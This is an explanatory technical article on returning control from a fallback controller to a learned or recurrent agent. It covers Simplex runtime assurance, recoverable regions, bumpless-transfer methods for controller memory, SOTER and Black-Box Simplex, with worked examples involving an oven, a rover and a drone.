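# Returning control from a fallback controller to a learned agent

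## What happens when control goes back to a learned agent

A learned agent is a controller made by machine learning, usually by training a neural network in simulation. When such an agent runs a machine, a simpler controller or a person often stands by to take over if something goes wrong. Handback is the next step, when the stand-in returns control to the agent.

A small drone is flying to a destination through airspace it shares with ten other aircraft, and a neural network controls its turns. When another aircraft comes too close, a collision-avoidance system overrides the network, steers the drone clear for two seconds, and then lets the network resume. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) simulates flights of this kind. Its scheduled overrides typically last one or two seconds, and those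 triggered by a nearby aircraft can last up to six. The simulated drone flies at a constant 1.5 metres per second and can turn by up to 60 degrees per second, so in two seconds it travels three metres, in an arena only 20 metres across, and may turn as much as 120 degrees. Once the danger has passed, the network has to continue from the position and heading that resulted from the override.

Control engineers call the system being controlled the plant. Here the plant is the drone and the traffic around it. Elsewhere it may be a tank, a car, or a diabetic patient whose blood sugar depends on an insulin pump. A feedback controller measures the plant, compares the measurement with a target, issues a command, and measures again. For example, when a hill slows a car below its set speed, cruise control opens the throttle until the car returns to that speed.

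A learned policy is also a feedback controller, but its rule comes from training instead of being written by a person. In reinforcement learning, a training program runs the policy through many simulated episodes and adjusts it to make actions that led to high reward more likely. Conrad and colleagues trained their policy for five million simulated time steps, with rewards for progress towards the destination and a penalty for collisions. The resulting function from observations to actions may perform very well, but it is hard to prove safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) notes that neural controllers are often too complex for a rigorous guarantee. The tutorial describes how to leave the controller unproven and guarantee safety with a separate mechanism that overrides it when necessary.

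The fallback controller supplies the commands during an override. It only has to keep the plant safe, so its designers can keep it simple. In two case studies from *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the fallback for a ground rover starts by braking as hard as it can, and the fallback for an artificial pancreas turns off the insulin pump, since no command can remove insulin from the patient. A person can also be the fallback, as a remote pilot is for a drone.

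### The Simplex architecture

Much of the work on this arrangement builds on Simplex, a design from the 1990s. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented it as a way to introduce new control software while the system is running, and demonstrated it on a process for depositing thin films in semiconductor manufacturing. Later work has used learned agents as the new software. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), for example, uses a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

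The architecture has three parts: an advanced controller, a baseline controller and a decision module. The advanced controller normally runs the plant but has not been proven safe. The baseline controller is the fallback, and its designers have verified it. At every time step, the decision module uses the plant's current state to check whether the advanced controller's proposed command is safe to execute. If it is, the module passes the command on. Otherwise, it switches to the baseline controller.

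A switch from the agent to the fallback controller is a takeover. The return condition is the test that must pass before handback to the agent. Early Simplex designs had hardly any such test. Phan and colleagues recount that the decision module disabled the advanced controller after a dangerous command, and the advanced controller stayed disabled until someone re-enabled it by hand. They found relatively little work on automatic return. More recently, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a decision module that switches back "once the system recovers", but this description doesn't specify what counts as recovery.

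Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two broad types of system. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the condition that caused the takeover ends. A latched system keeps the fallback in control until a separate release condition is met: a fixed time has passed, the plant has reached a particular configuration, or a human operator has assessed the problem and handed control back.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built latched versions on two real machines. The first is an inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor must keep balanced upright. They compute an index that is 0 at perfect balance and reaches 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback controller can restore balance. The fallback controller takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the learned agent only once the index has dropped below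 0.1. On the second machine, a rover that drives along corridors, an emergency stop ends only when a human operator acknowledges it.

The vocabulary varies from one group to the next, although the roles stay the same:

| Role | Phan and colleagues | Hobbs and colleagues | Nesti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned agent | Advanced or neural controller | Primary controller | High-performance controller |
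| Fallback controller | Baseline controller | Backup controller | Safe controller |
| Part that switches | Decision module | Decision logic | Safety monitor |
| Return condition | Reverse switching condition | Release condition | Threshold for a "safe subset" of states |

### The recoverable region

The decision module has to act before a collision becomes unavoidable, so it cannot just check whether the plant currently satisfies the safety constraint. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which still satisfies the constraint because it has not hit anything, although the driver can no longer prevent a crash. The module therefore has to work with a smaller set of states, the recoverable region, from which the fallback controller can still keep the plant safe.

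For a vehicle whose fallback is to brake, the region of recoverable states can be calculated with basic physics. A vehicle at speed v with maximum deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. The rover in Phan and colleagues' study has a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and brakes at up to 1.6 metres per second squared, so it needs 0.64/3.2 = 0.2 metres. At half the speed it would need a quarter of the distance, 0.05 metres. The rover must also stop 0.2 metres short of any obstacle, and its designers add 0.01 metres for anything that might stick out between two sensor beams. At full speed, then, a state is recoverable if the sensors measure the nearest obstacle as at least 0.41 metres away.

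The fallback controller has to take over one step before the rover would leave the set of recoverable states. The rover's controller issues a command every tenth of a second, and at full speed the rover travels 8 centimetres in that time. Suppose the nearest obstacle is 0.45 metres ahead and the agent proposes to drive straight on at full speed. The rover's current state is recoverable, but after the next step the obstacle would be 0.37 metres away, which is too close. The decision module therefore rejects the command, and the fallback controller brakes.

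Phan and colleagues define the recoverable region for any plant. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows when the plant is in state s and receives command a, and let β(s) be the command that the fallback controller gives in state s. The recoverable region is the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and that contains f(s, β(s)) whenever it contains s. A plant that starts in this region therefore stays in it for as long as the fallback controller is in control.

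The recoverable region depends only on the plant and the fallback controller, not on the agent. A rover with brakes half as strong would have a smaller region, because it would need 0.4 metres to stop from full speed. If the plant is inside its recoverable region at handback, the fallback controller could rescue it again, but the agent may still perform poorly from there.

Phan and colleagues require that the return condition never be true in a state where the agent could trigger an immediate takeover. They argue that the choice of return condition does not otherwise affect safety, because the decision module keeps checking every command after handback. This is right under their assumptions, and a poor handback only reduces performance, as the agent regains control, proposes another dangerous command and loses control again. But these strong assumptions include a model that predicts the plant's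 next step and controllers with access to the plant's full state, and the drone's network lacks that access.

### Controllers with an internal state

A controller that computes each command only from the current measurement can start at any moment without preparation. The fallback controller on Nesti and colleagues' pendulum works this way, multiplying the current error by fixed numbers.

A proportional-integral (PI) controller, one of the commonest kinds in industry, does depend on the past. Its command is

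u = K_p · e + K_i · ∫ e dt

where e is the current error, the integral is the sum of all errors so far, and K_p and K_i are constants that the engineer sets. The integral is the controller's internal state, meaning what it carries from one step to the next. Consider cruise control on a long climb. Once the car holds its set speed the error is zero and the first term vanishes, so the throttle that keeps the car moving uphill comes entirely from the stored integral. Now the driver takes over, the road levels out, and the driver switches cruise control back on. If the integral still has its old value, the car gets a hill's worth of throttle on a flat road and surges forward. (The value can also drift far off if the integrator keeps summing errors while somebody else drives, a problem called integrator windup.)

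A recurrent neural network's internal state is harder to interpret than a PI controller's. At each step, the network combines its previous memory, a list of numbers, with the new observation to produce an updated memory, z_t = F(z_{t−1}, o_t), where z is the memory and o the observation. It computes its action from the updated memory. Training determines what the numbers encode, so an engineer may not be able to interpret any one of them the way they can see that a PI controller's integral is too large.

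Designers accept this opacity because of partial observability, where the measurements at one moment do not reveal the plant's whole state. The simulated drone receives tracks, some out of date, for at most three aircraft within eight metres. It repeatedly receives the direction of its destination for half a second, then goes without it for four seconds. Only the memory can carry the direction through those four seconds, and a two-second override can fall entirely within them.

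During the override, the network still receives observations and updates its memory, but the turns it proposes have no effect, and another controller is steering the flight it observes. In training without interruptions, it had updated its memory only while its own actions steered the flight.

The neural controllers of Phan and colleagues and of Nesti and colleagues are feedforward networks, which map the current state or sensor reading to a command and have no memory of this sort. The return conditions in those studies therefore do not check memory, and the studies' good results do not carry over to a recurrent agent without further argument.

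### Three things that can be wrong at handback

The plant may be in a bad state when the agent regains control. The fallback controller has kept it safe by its own criteria, but that can leave a rover stopped with its front close to a wall, or a drone pointing away from its destination with traffic on both sides. Both states may be recoverable but still poor starting points for the agent, particularly if it rarely encountered similar states in training.

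The agent's internal state may no longer fit the plant, even when the plant is in good condition. The car on the level road is in no danger until the cruise controller applies its stored throttle. The two faults can also occur together and make each other worse, since an incorrect memory produces odd commands, which drive the plant into unusual states. Conrad and colleagues found that the altered flight path and the altered memory both did harm after handback.

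The fault that caused the takeover may still be there when control goes back to the agent. When somebody pushed Nesti and colleagues' pendulum, the push was over by the time the fallback controller had restored its balance, so the network could resume. But if the cause lies in the agent, returning the plant to a safe state does not fix it. A fixed feedforward network gives the same output for the same input, so it will propose the same dangerous command when the plant comes back to the state that led to it. Phan and colleagues retrain the network while the fallback controller is in charge for this reason. The cause may also lie in the computer. Nesti and colleagues' safety monitor checks whether the network's commands arrive on time, which can't be inferred from the pendulum being balanced.

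The fault may instead be in the plant. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, points out that a physical failure can change how the plant responds to commands, so a Simplex design made for the healthy plant may not work for the damaged one. This is worse than a fault in the agent, because the recoverable region was calculated for the healthy plant. With worn brakes, for example, the braking rover needs more than 0.2 metres to stop, and a decision module that still uses that figure will report some unsafe states as safe.

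Four views of what makes the return safe have grown up around these faults, largely in separate literatures:

1. Match the returning controller's internal state to the command already acting on the plant, which addresses a memory that no longer fits.
2. Return control once measurements show the plant well inside a safe region, which addresses a bad plant state.
3. Test the agent before its commands take effect again, by simulating what it would do next or by recording its proposals without executing them, which addresses a fault that persists in the agent.
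4. Train the agent with interruptions from the start, so that it can work from a disturbed memory and, to some extent, from a plant state that another controller left behind.

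## First view: match the returning controller's internal state to the system

Control engineers dealt with handback long before neural networks controlled machines, because operators of industrial plants often switch a process from automatic to manual control and back. The engineers focus on the returning controller, whose internal state must fit the plant's current state before it regains control. Usually it doesn't, because an idle controller keeps adding up errors that its commands can no longer correct.

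### A worked example of windup

Take an oven with temperature y and heater power u, both in scaled units. The temperature follows

10 · dy/dt = −y + u

so if the heater stays at one setting, the temperature drifts towards that same number and covers about 63% of the distance in ten seconds. A PI controller runs the heater:

u = 2e + I, with dI/dt = 0.2e

where e is the target minus the temperature and I is the stored integral. At takeover the oven sits exactly at its target of 0.5. The error is zero, so the integral alone supplies the heat, and y = u = I = 0.5.

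The fallback controller now holds the heater at 0.5 for 60 seconds, and the temperature stays at 0.5. Right after the takeover, somebody raises the target to 0.6. The idle PI controller receives a steady error of 0.1, so its integral grows by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 every second, from 0.5 to 1.7 after 60 seconds.

If the PI controller regains control at this point, its first command is 2 × 0.1 + 1.7 = 1.9. The heater was at 0.5, so the command jumps by 1.4, although the oven needs only 0.6 to stay at the new target. Solving the two equations shows that the temperature rises past 0.6 and peaks at about 0.88 roughly eight seconds after handback. It doesn't settle within 0.01 of the target until about 48 seconds after handback, because the integral can shrink only while the oven is above the target.

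### Tracking and direct setting

Tracking keeps the idle controller's output close to the command that is really acting on the plant. The engineer adds a correction to the integral:

dI/dt = 0.2e + (u_applied − u_controller)/T

Whenever the idle controller's proposal rises above the applied command, the second term pulls the integral down at a rate set by the constant T. With T = 1 second, the two terms cancel when the proposal exceeds the applied command by 0.02, and the integral settles there. The controller then proposes 0.52, so the command jumps by 0.02 at handback instead of 1.4.

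A smaller T would shrink the remaining jump, which is 0.02 × T, but it also means stronger correction, which isn't always possible. Yamé and Kinnaert (2007), in *On Bumps and Reduction of Switching Transients in Multicontroller Systems*, point out that some controllers have unstable zeros, which limit how strong the correction can be. Past that limit, forcing the output to match makes the idle controller's internal state grow without bound.

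The alternative is to do nothing during the idle period and overwrite the integral at the moment of return. The command should be 0.5 and the error term contributes 0.2, so the engineer sets I = 0.3. The first command is then exactly 0.5, with no jump. The temperature rises without overshooting the target and comes within 0.01 of it after about 30 seconds.

Herbst (2021), in *A Minimum-Footprint Implementation of Discrete-Time ADRC*, offers the same choice for active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which estimates everything its simple plant model leaves out as a single disturbance and cancels it. If there is enough time before the return, the idle controller runs with its output limiter locked to the applied command until its stored values settle. Otherwise, the program calculates the stored values one by one, working backwards through the controller's equations from the current measurement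 and the applied command.

Tracking therefore needs a quiet period. Connecting a new generating unit to a small power network requires a change of controllers, and *A decentralized scalable approach to voltage control of DC islanded microgrids* (Tucci, Riverso and colleagues, 2015) advises operators to hold the voltage targets constant beforehand until the transfer scheme has settled. In the paper's simulation, two 48-volt units joined with no significant disturbance to the voltages.

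An ADRC controller's memory has a meaning that an engineer can state, which makes it easy to say what a correct starting value is. In an earlier paper, Herbst (2016), in *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control*, starts the memory of a second-order controller at

(y, 0, −b₀ · u)

The three entries are the plant's output, its rate of change, and the estimated disturbance. b₀ measures how strongly the command acts on the plant. These values describe a plant at rest, where the disturbance cancels the command. Herbst's guidelines assume that the output has already reached its target. Under that condition, a simulated power converter passed from manual to automatic control at 250 volts without a bump.

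The oven does not meet that condition, because its temperature is 0.5 and its target is 0.6. If an engineer treated it as resting at its target, they would set the integral to 0.5 instead of 0.3, and the command would jump from 0.5 to 0.7.

### Jumps that do no harm

That jump is an improvement because the oven, starting from I = 0.5, comes within 0.01 of its target in about 12 seconds instead of 30, still without overshooting. The extra 0.2 of heat is this controller's normal response when a target rises by 0.1. The jump-free start suppresses that response by setting the integral to only 0.3, and the controller then needs time to raise it to the 0.6 that the oven requires in the long run.

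So the size of the jump is a poor measure of how well a return has gone. Yamé and Kinnaert propose a better one. They compare the real plant with an ideal one in which the returning controller had been connected all along. Let ξ be the joint state, meaning the controller's memory and the plant's state written as one list, and let Δξ be the gap between the ideal and the actual joint state at the moment of return, t_s. For linear controllers and plants, the later deviation from the ideal is

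ξ_tr(t) = Φ(t, t_s) · Δξ

where the matrix Φ describes how the plant and controller, once connected, carry a state forward in time. The deviation in the command follows from it:

u_tr(t) = (H  −JC) · ξ_tr(t)

Here H is the matrix that turns the controller's memory into a command, J is the controller's immediate response to an error, and C picks out the plant's measured output. If Δξ is zero, there is no unwanted transient, even if the command jumps at the switch. Yamé and Kinnaert also warn that a continuous command can still be followed by very poor behaviour.

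If the PI controller had stayed in charge of the oven, the temperature and the integral would both have reached about 0.6 within the minute. The unmatched return starts with the temperature at 0.5 and the integral at 1.7, so the temperature is off by 0.1 and the integral by 1.1. An engineer can overwrite the integral but not the temperature. Setting the integral to 0.6 is not the best choice, because that value suits an oven that is already hot, and the temperature overshoots slightly, to 0.6125. The integral should match the oven's current state.

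To keep the two consistent, Yamé and Kinnaert rebuild a whole set of controllers around one shared memory, which the actual error e and the applied command u both drive:

dx₁/dt = A·x₁ + b·e

dx₂/dt = A·x₂ + b·(u − b₀·e)

Each controller i then computes its own command from this memory, u_i = β_i·x₁ + α_i·x₂ + b₀·e. Only the fixed weights β_i and α_i differ between controllers. (The constant b₀ sets the controllers' immediate response to an error and is unrelated to Herbst's b₀.) The designer chooses A so that old values fade, and the memory cannot wind up. For the oven's PI controller, this scheme reduces algebraically to tracking, and the choice of A sets T.

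Yamé and Kinnaert simulated a simple plant that switches controllers after ten seconds. The switch badly disturbed the output when the two controllers ran separately, but caused no transient when they used the shared memory. Their proof covers switches made when the plant has settled with zero error, which is an easier condition than the plant would be in after most emergencies.

### Conditioning

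An older technique also produces the harmless jump from 0.5 to 0.7. In *Conditioning technique, a general anti-windup and bumpless transfer method* (1987), Hanus, Kinnaert and Henrotte treat the mismatch as a problem with the target, because the idle controller has been computing with one that the plant was not following. They replace it with the target that would have made the controller issue the command actually applied.

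Write the controller as dx/dt = Ax + B(r − y) and u = Cx + D(r − y), where x is its memory and r its target. The substitute target is

r* = r + D⁻¹(u_applied − u)

and the controller uses r* instead of r when it updates its memory. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

dx/dt = (A − BD⁻¹C)x + BD⁻¹ · u_applied

The original target has dropped out, and the memory now depends only on the command that the plant received.

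For the oven, the PI controller with I = 0.5 proposes 0.7 while the fallback applies 0.5, so r* = 0.6 + (0.5 − 0.7)/2 = 0.5, which is the temperature the fallback controller was maintaining. With this substitute target, the error is zero and the integral stays at 0.5 however long the override lasts. At handback the real target of 0.6 returns, and the controller responds as it would to any change of target, producing the 12-second rise.

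The formula divides by D, the controller's immediate response to its target, so it cannot work for a controller whose output reacts only after a delay.

### Fitting the memory to the record

One subtraction was enough to set the oven's integral, but a controller with a dozen stored numbers needs a general rule. In *H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025), Grapentin, Hans and Raisch use a rule they credit to Paxman and Vinnicombe. The paper's turbine has two controllers. In weak wind, one extracts as much power as possible, and in strong wind, the other follows a power level that the grid operator sets.

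The rule looks for the memory with which the incoming controller could most nearly have produced the last command itself. In discrete time, with all signals measured from the turbine's operating point, the controller obeys

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·v(k)

w(k) = C·x(k) + D·v(k)

where v is a hypothetical measurement and w a hypothetical command. If the switch happens at step k, the program chooses x(k−1), v(k−1) and w(k−1) to minimise

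|w(k−1) − u(k−1)|² + |v(k−1) − y(k−1)|²

where u and y are the recorded command and measurement. It then runs the first equation for one step to get the starting memory x(k). This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so it takes very little computing. Applied to the oven it gives I ≈ 0.3, the jump-free start with the slow approach.

The turbine controllers issue only two commands, blade pitch and generator torque, but store more than two numbers. Many internal states therefore fit the commands recorded at a single step equally well. These states may lead to different commands later, so a longer record would narrow the choice.

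Grapentin and colleagues tested the scheme on a detailed simulation of a 3.4-megawatt turbine. As the wind dropped, control switched between the two controllers several times within ten seconds, without a large jump in pitch or torque. They don't report the same test without the memory reset, so it is unclear how much the reset contributed to the smoothness.

### Slow and fast parts

In *Bumpless Transfer for Adaptive Switching Controls*, Cheong and Safonov also consider what happens to the command after the switch. They divide a controller into a slow part, such as an integral, and a fast part, such as a term that responds to the error's rate of change and whose response decays within hundredths of a second. The command is the sum of the two, so keeping it continuous at the switch determines only the sum, not the value of each part. Suppose the right command is 5, and the slow part supplies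 −15 and the fast part 20. The command is correct at handback, but the fast part decays almost at once and the command drops to −15.

To avoid this, they reset the fast memory to zero and let the slow memory supply whatever the command needs:

x_fast = 0

x_slow = C_s† · [u − (D_s + D_f)·e]

Here u is the last command before the switch, and D_s and D_f are the immediate responses of the two parts. C_s† is the pseudoinverse of C_s, the standard substitute for an inverse when a matrix is not square. Putting these values into the controller's output equation gives exactly u, provided the slow part stores at least as many numbers as the controller has outputs. The oven's PI controller has only a slow part, and the formula again gives 0.5 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.3.

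*Improved Bumpless Transfer with Slow-fast Controller Decomposition*, a later paper by Cheong and Safonov, tests whether the extra condition matters. It simulates an unstable plant under a controller that cannot stabilise it, then switches after two seconds to one that can. It compares the slow-fast reset with an older method by Arehart and Wolovich that guarantees only a continuous command. The older method avoided a jump, but a sharp transient followed immediately in both the command and the plant's output. Both stayed much smoother with the slow-fast reset. For controllers with no slow part, the paper adds an artificial slow state that receives no input and only supplies the starting command.

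The reasoning still has a gap, because zero is the fast part's resting value only when the error is zero. If a large error remains at handback, the fast part immediately starts to move away from zero, and the command can still change quickly.

The slow-fast method needs the controller's matrices but no model of the plant, and Cheong and Safonov say the same of conditioning and of Turner and Walker's method, described below. These methods should therefore be robust when the plant is poorly understood. However, Jussiau, Leclercq and colleagues (2024), in *Data-driven stabilization of an oscillating flow with LTI controllers*, found that the published transfer methods, including Cheong and Safonov's, performed inconsistently when they added one controller after another to damp the vortices behind a cylinder in a simulated flow. They suspect the cause is their crude model of the flow, which ignores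 nonlinearity and averages over time. That explains the trouble better for methods that use a plant model than for those that don't.

Jussiau and colleagues settled on something simpler. They started each new controller with an empty memory and accepted a moderate transient. Once it had passed, they swapped in a simplified version of the controller, whose memory they calculated by running the recorded measurements y through it:

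x(T) = ∫₀ᵀ e^{A(T−τ)} · B · y(τ) dτ

This works if the controller's starting memory has faded by time T. The integral in the oven's PI controller never fades, and replaying the recorded errors through that controller would produce 1.7 again. The oven example does not show whether a recurrent network's memory fades.

### Steering the idle controller through its inputs

Turner and Walker's *Linear quadratic bumpless transfer* (2000) leaves the memory alone. During the idle period, their scheme disconnects the controller from the true error e and feeds it an artificial error α instead. It chooses α to minimise

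J = ½ ∫ [W_u · (u_idle − u_applied)² + W_e · (α − e)²] dt

The first term penalises disagreement between the idle controller's proposal and the command acting on the plant. The second penalises straying from the true error, and the engineer sets the weights W_u and W_e to trade one against the other. Because the controller is linear and the costs are squares, standard theory gives the answer as a fixed formula:

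α = F · (x, u_applied, e)

The engineer calculates the gain matrix F in advance. During the override, F acts as a small controller that regulates the idle controller. Yamé and Kinnaert object that the method smooths the transfer in only one direction. This limitation doesn't matter for handback if the fallback controller has no internal state to match.

In the oven example, the integral stays constant only when its input is zero. To hold the idle controller's proposal at 0.5, the scheme must therefore feed it an error of 0 when the true error is 0.1. If somebody turns the scheme on late, when the integral has already reached 1.7, an artificial error of −0.6 for ten seconds would bring it back down to 0.5. That error would be correct for an oven 0.6 too hot, but the real oven is 0.1 too cold. The false error does no harm because the integral stores only a sum, and 0.5 is a good value for that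 sum.

### What each method has to access

| Method | Read the internal state? | Write it? | Know the controller's equations? | Change only its inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | No | Yes, a correction at every step | Only which stored value to correct | No |
| Conditioning | No | No | Only its immediate response, D | Yes, the target |
| Direct setting | No | Yes, once | Yes | No |
| Least-squares fit | No | Yes, once | Yes | No |
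| Slow-fast reset | No | Yes, once | Yes, divided into slow and fast parts | No |
| Linear-quadratic steering | Yes, at every step | No | Yes | Yes, the error |

Anyone who runs a recurrent network on their own computer can look up its equations and write to its memory, but it is hard to know what to write. For the oven, the linear rule I = u − 2e converts a desired command directly into a memory, and the formulas for the other methods also rely on linear equations. A network's action depends on hundreds of stored numbers through nonlinear functions, and many different memories could lead to the same turn of a drone.

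Changing only the inputs looks much more promising for such an agent, and for one whose internals its operator cannot access. As published, Turner and Walker's method needs the controller's state and equations to calculate α, and conditioning needs D. But an engineer could replace the calculation with a search by running several copies of the agent during the override, feeding each one slightly different observations, and keeping the copy whose proposed action comes closest to the fallback controller's command. That requires only the ability to copy the agent, supply its inputs and record its outputs.

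The objection is that a learned agent's memory holds estimates of the world as well as what the agent needs to produce its next command. The network flying Conrad and colleagues' drone, for example, has to remember the direction of its destination between readings. Suppose the collision-avoidance system is turning the drone left, and the search finds that the network also proposes a left turn if its observations place the destination on the left. The two commands match exactly at handback, but the network's memory may now hold the wrong direction for the destination. If the next true reading is four seconds away, the drone could fly six metres in the wrong direction, nearly a third of the way across its arena.

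Turner and Walker's second cost term limits how far the false inputs can differ from the true ones. For a linear controller, this also limits the effect on its memory, since doubling the difference doubles the effect. The effect on a network's memory isn't proportional in this way, so a small change to one observation, such as moving an aircraft from just outside to just inside a critical distance, might greatly change what the network stores.

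This difficulty affects some methods of feeding the idle controller more than others. Yamé and Kinnaert's shared memory and Herbst's disturbance estimator both receive accurate information, because their input is the command actually applied to the plant. Yamé and Kinnaert note that their shared memory therefore contains an implicit estimate of the plant's state. A learned agent could also receive the applied command as an extra observation, but only a network trained with that input could use it.

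### Smooth starts to wrong actions

Suppose the oven's PI controller returns with a target of 0.9 instead of the correct 0.6. Its error is now 0.4, so an engineer who matches the command sets the integral to 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.3. The first command is 0.5, the same as in the jump-free return with the correct target, so a monitor that checks only for a jump at handback would pass both returns.

A monitor that rejects large jumps in the command would also reject some good returns. If an obstacle appears in front of a rover at the moment of handback, the agent should brake hard, which requires a large jump in the command.

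In the oven with the wrong target, the heater power rises smoothly from 0.5, and the temperature rises with it. About seven seconds after handback it passes 0.6 and keeps climbing towards 0.9.

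## Second view: return control once the physical system is safe

A temperature limit would catch the oven's wrong target, whatever its cause. If a fallback controller takes over whenever the oven comes close to overheating, the oven stays safe and nobody has to inspect the PI controller's integral. Engineers who work on runtime assurance, which guarantees safety by monitoring a system while it runs, apply the same reasoning to learned agents. They see no need to know how the agent works if the physical system has enough margin at handback for the fallback controller to step in again before anything goes wrong.

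A proof that covers only the plant and the fallback controller remains valid when somebody retrains or replaces the agent, and it is no harder for a large network than for a small one. The agent's memory doesn't need to be readable, because the proof allows for any command the agent could give.

### SOTER

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) presents a framework for programming robots that includes a rule for returning control, with a safety proof. For each agent, the programmer specifies a fallback controller, a sampling period Δ, a set of safe states φ_safe and a smaller set φ_safer. A compiler generates the decision module, which checks the plant every Δ seconds.

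Let Reach(s, t) be the set of all states that the plant could enter within time t, starting from s, whatever commands it receives. The decision module follows two rules:

- If the agent is in control and Reach(s, 2Δ) is not entirely inside φ_safe, the fallback controller takes over.
- If the fallback controller is in control and s is in φ_safer, control returns to the agent.

The module looks 2Δ ahead because up to Δ can pass before it next checks the plant, and up to Δ more before the fallback controller issues its first command.

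These rules divide the plant's states into nested regions, numbered from the outside in. R1 contains the unsafe states, and R2 is all of φ_safe. No commands can take the plant out of φ_safe within Δ from a state in R3, or within 2Δ from a state in R4. R5 is φ_safer, where the agent regains control. If the agent drives the plant out of R4, the decision module detects this at its next check, while the plant is still in R3 and the fallback controller has time to act.

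The programmer has to choose the sets and the fallback controller so that three conditions hold:

- Under the fallback controller, a plant that starts in φ_safe never leaves it. This means φ_safe must lie inside the recoverable region.
- From any state in φ_safer, no commands can take the plant out of φ_safe within 2Δ.
- From any state in φ_safe, the fallback controller eventually brings the plant into φ_safer and keeps it there for at least Δ.

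The safety proof covers one sampling period at a time. If control has just returned, the plant is in φ_safer, so nothing the agent does can make it unsafe before the next check. If the agent keeps control, the plant has just passed the 2Δ test. If the fallback controller takes over, the plant cannot leave φ_safe for at least another Δ, and the fallback controller acts within that time. The plant therefore never leaves φ_safe. The proof uses the range of commands that the agent can output, but not how the agent chooses among them. The third condition is not needed for safety and only ensures that the agent eventually gets control back.

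### A vehicle approaching a wall

Suppose a vehicle is driving straight at a wall. It can accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared and brake at up to 2, and Δ is half a second. Let φ_safe contain every state from which the vehicle can still stop before the wall. At speed v, the vehicle must then be at least v²/4 metres from the wall.

Before handback, the decision module has to allow for the worst the agent could do in 2Δ, which is to accelerate as hard as possible for one second. The vehicle would travel v + 0.5 metres and reach a speed of v + 1, and it would then need (v + 1)²/4 metres to stop. Control can return only if the distance d to the wall satisfies

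d ≥ v + 0.5 + (v + 1)²/4

The same calculation for half a second gives the boundary of R3.

| Speed (m/s) | Can still stop (R2) | Safe for Δ whatever the agent does (R3) | Safe for 2Δ whatever the agent does (R4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 0.19 m | 0.75 m |
| 1 | 0.25 m | 1.19 m | 2.5 m |
| 2 | 1 m | 2.69 m | 4.75 m |

Let φ_safer be as large as the conditions allow, which makes it equal to R4. The agent drives the vehicle at a steady 2 metres per second. At one check the wall is 5 metres away and the agent keeps control. Half a second later the distance is 4 metres, less than the required 4.75, so the fallback controller takes over and brakes. By the next check the vehicle has slowed to 1 metre per second and is 3.25 metres from the wall. That is more than the 2.5 metres required at this speed, so the agent regains control.

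If the agent now accelerates as hard as it can, it loses control again at the next check. SOTER guarantees the agent only one period of control after each handback. If this repeats, the vehicle moves forward in ever smaller steps until it stops about 0.56 metres from the wall. It is safe there, but the agent cannot regain control because a stationary vehicle must be at least 0.75 metres from the wall. A fallback controller that only brakes would leave the vehicle there permanently, which violates the third condition, so the fallback controller must also be able to back the vehicle away.

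A shorter period would make the rule less conservative. With Δ at a tenth of a second, a vehicle moving at 2 metres per second would need only 1.63 metres instead of 4.75.

Desai and colleagues also set φ_safer equal to R4 when they tested SOTER on a drone that flew between fixed points among obstacles. The unprotected controller took 10 seconds on average to fly the route but could hit obstacles. The fallback controller alone took 24 seconds, and the two together took 14. In a longer test, a simulated drone flew for 104 hours and about 1,500 kilometres, with the unverified controllers in control more than 96% of the time. Returning control based only on the plant's state can therefore preserve most of the performance.

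### Black-Box Simplex

SOTER depends on a fallback controller that somebody has proven safe in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning physical machines under computer control.) Their decision module always holds a sequence of commands that it has already checked, and it can carry out that sequence even if the agent and the fallback controller both fail. At every time step:

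1. The agent proposes one command.
2. The fallback controller adds a series of commands that should bring the plant to safety afterwards.
3. The decision module predicts where the whole sequence would take the plant. If the sequence is safe, the module stores it in place of the old one. Otherwise it keeps the old one.
4. The module sends the first command of the stored sequence to the plant and deletes it from the sequence. Once only one command is left, the module repeats that command indefinitely.

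The module accepts only permanently safe sequences, meaning those that keep the plant within its limits at every later step, including while the last command repeats, for every disturbance the plant model allows. For example, a drone's sequence might end with the drone on the ground.

This design needs no separate condition for returning control. After a rejection, the plant follows the stored sequence while the agent keeps proposing commands. As soon as a new sequence that begins with the agent's command passes the check, the plant receives that command, so control can return after a single step.

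Mehmood and colleagues prove safety by induction. The system starts with a permanently safe sequence of commands in store. If the stored sequence is permanently safe at some step, the decision module still holds a permanently safe sequence after its check, because it replaces the stored one only with another that is permanently safe. The module then sends the first command to the plant. The remaining commands are permanently safe from the plant's next state, because they continue the same safe course, so the module also holds a permanently safe sequence at the next step. The system therefore stays safe whatever the agent and the fallback controller output, provided that the decision module never accepts an unsafe sequence.

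A module that rejected every new sequence would also satisfy this theorem, and the agent would never be in control. A second theorem, on transparency, therefore gives three conditions under which the plant receives the agent's command at every step:

- Every command that the agent proposes leads to a state from which a permanently safe sequence exists.
- Whenever a permanently safe sequence beginning with the agent's command exists, the fallback controller finds one.
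- The decision module accepts every permanently safe sequence.

Real controllers will not meet the second condition perfectly. When the fallback controller fails to find a safe sequence that exists, the agent loses control unnecessarily, but the plant stays safe.

In one simulation, 12 robots started on a circle with a radius of 10 units and had to cross to the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of each other. The decision module rejected the new sequence ten times and used the stored one instead. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

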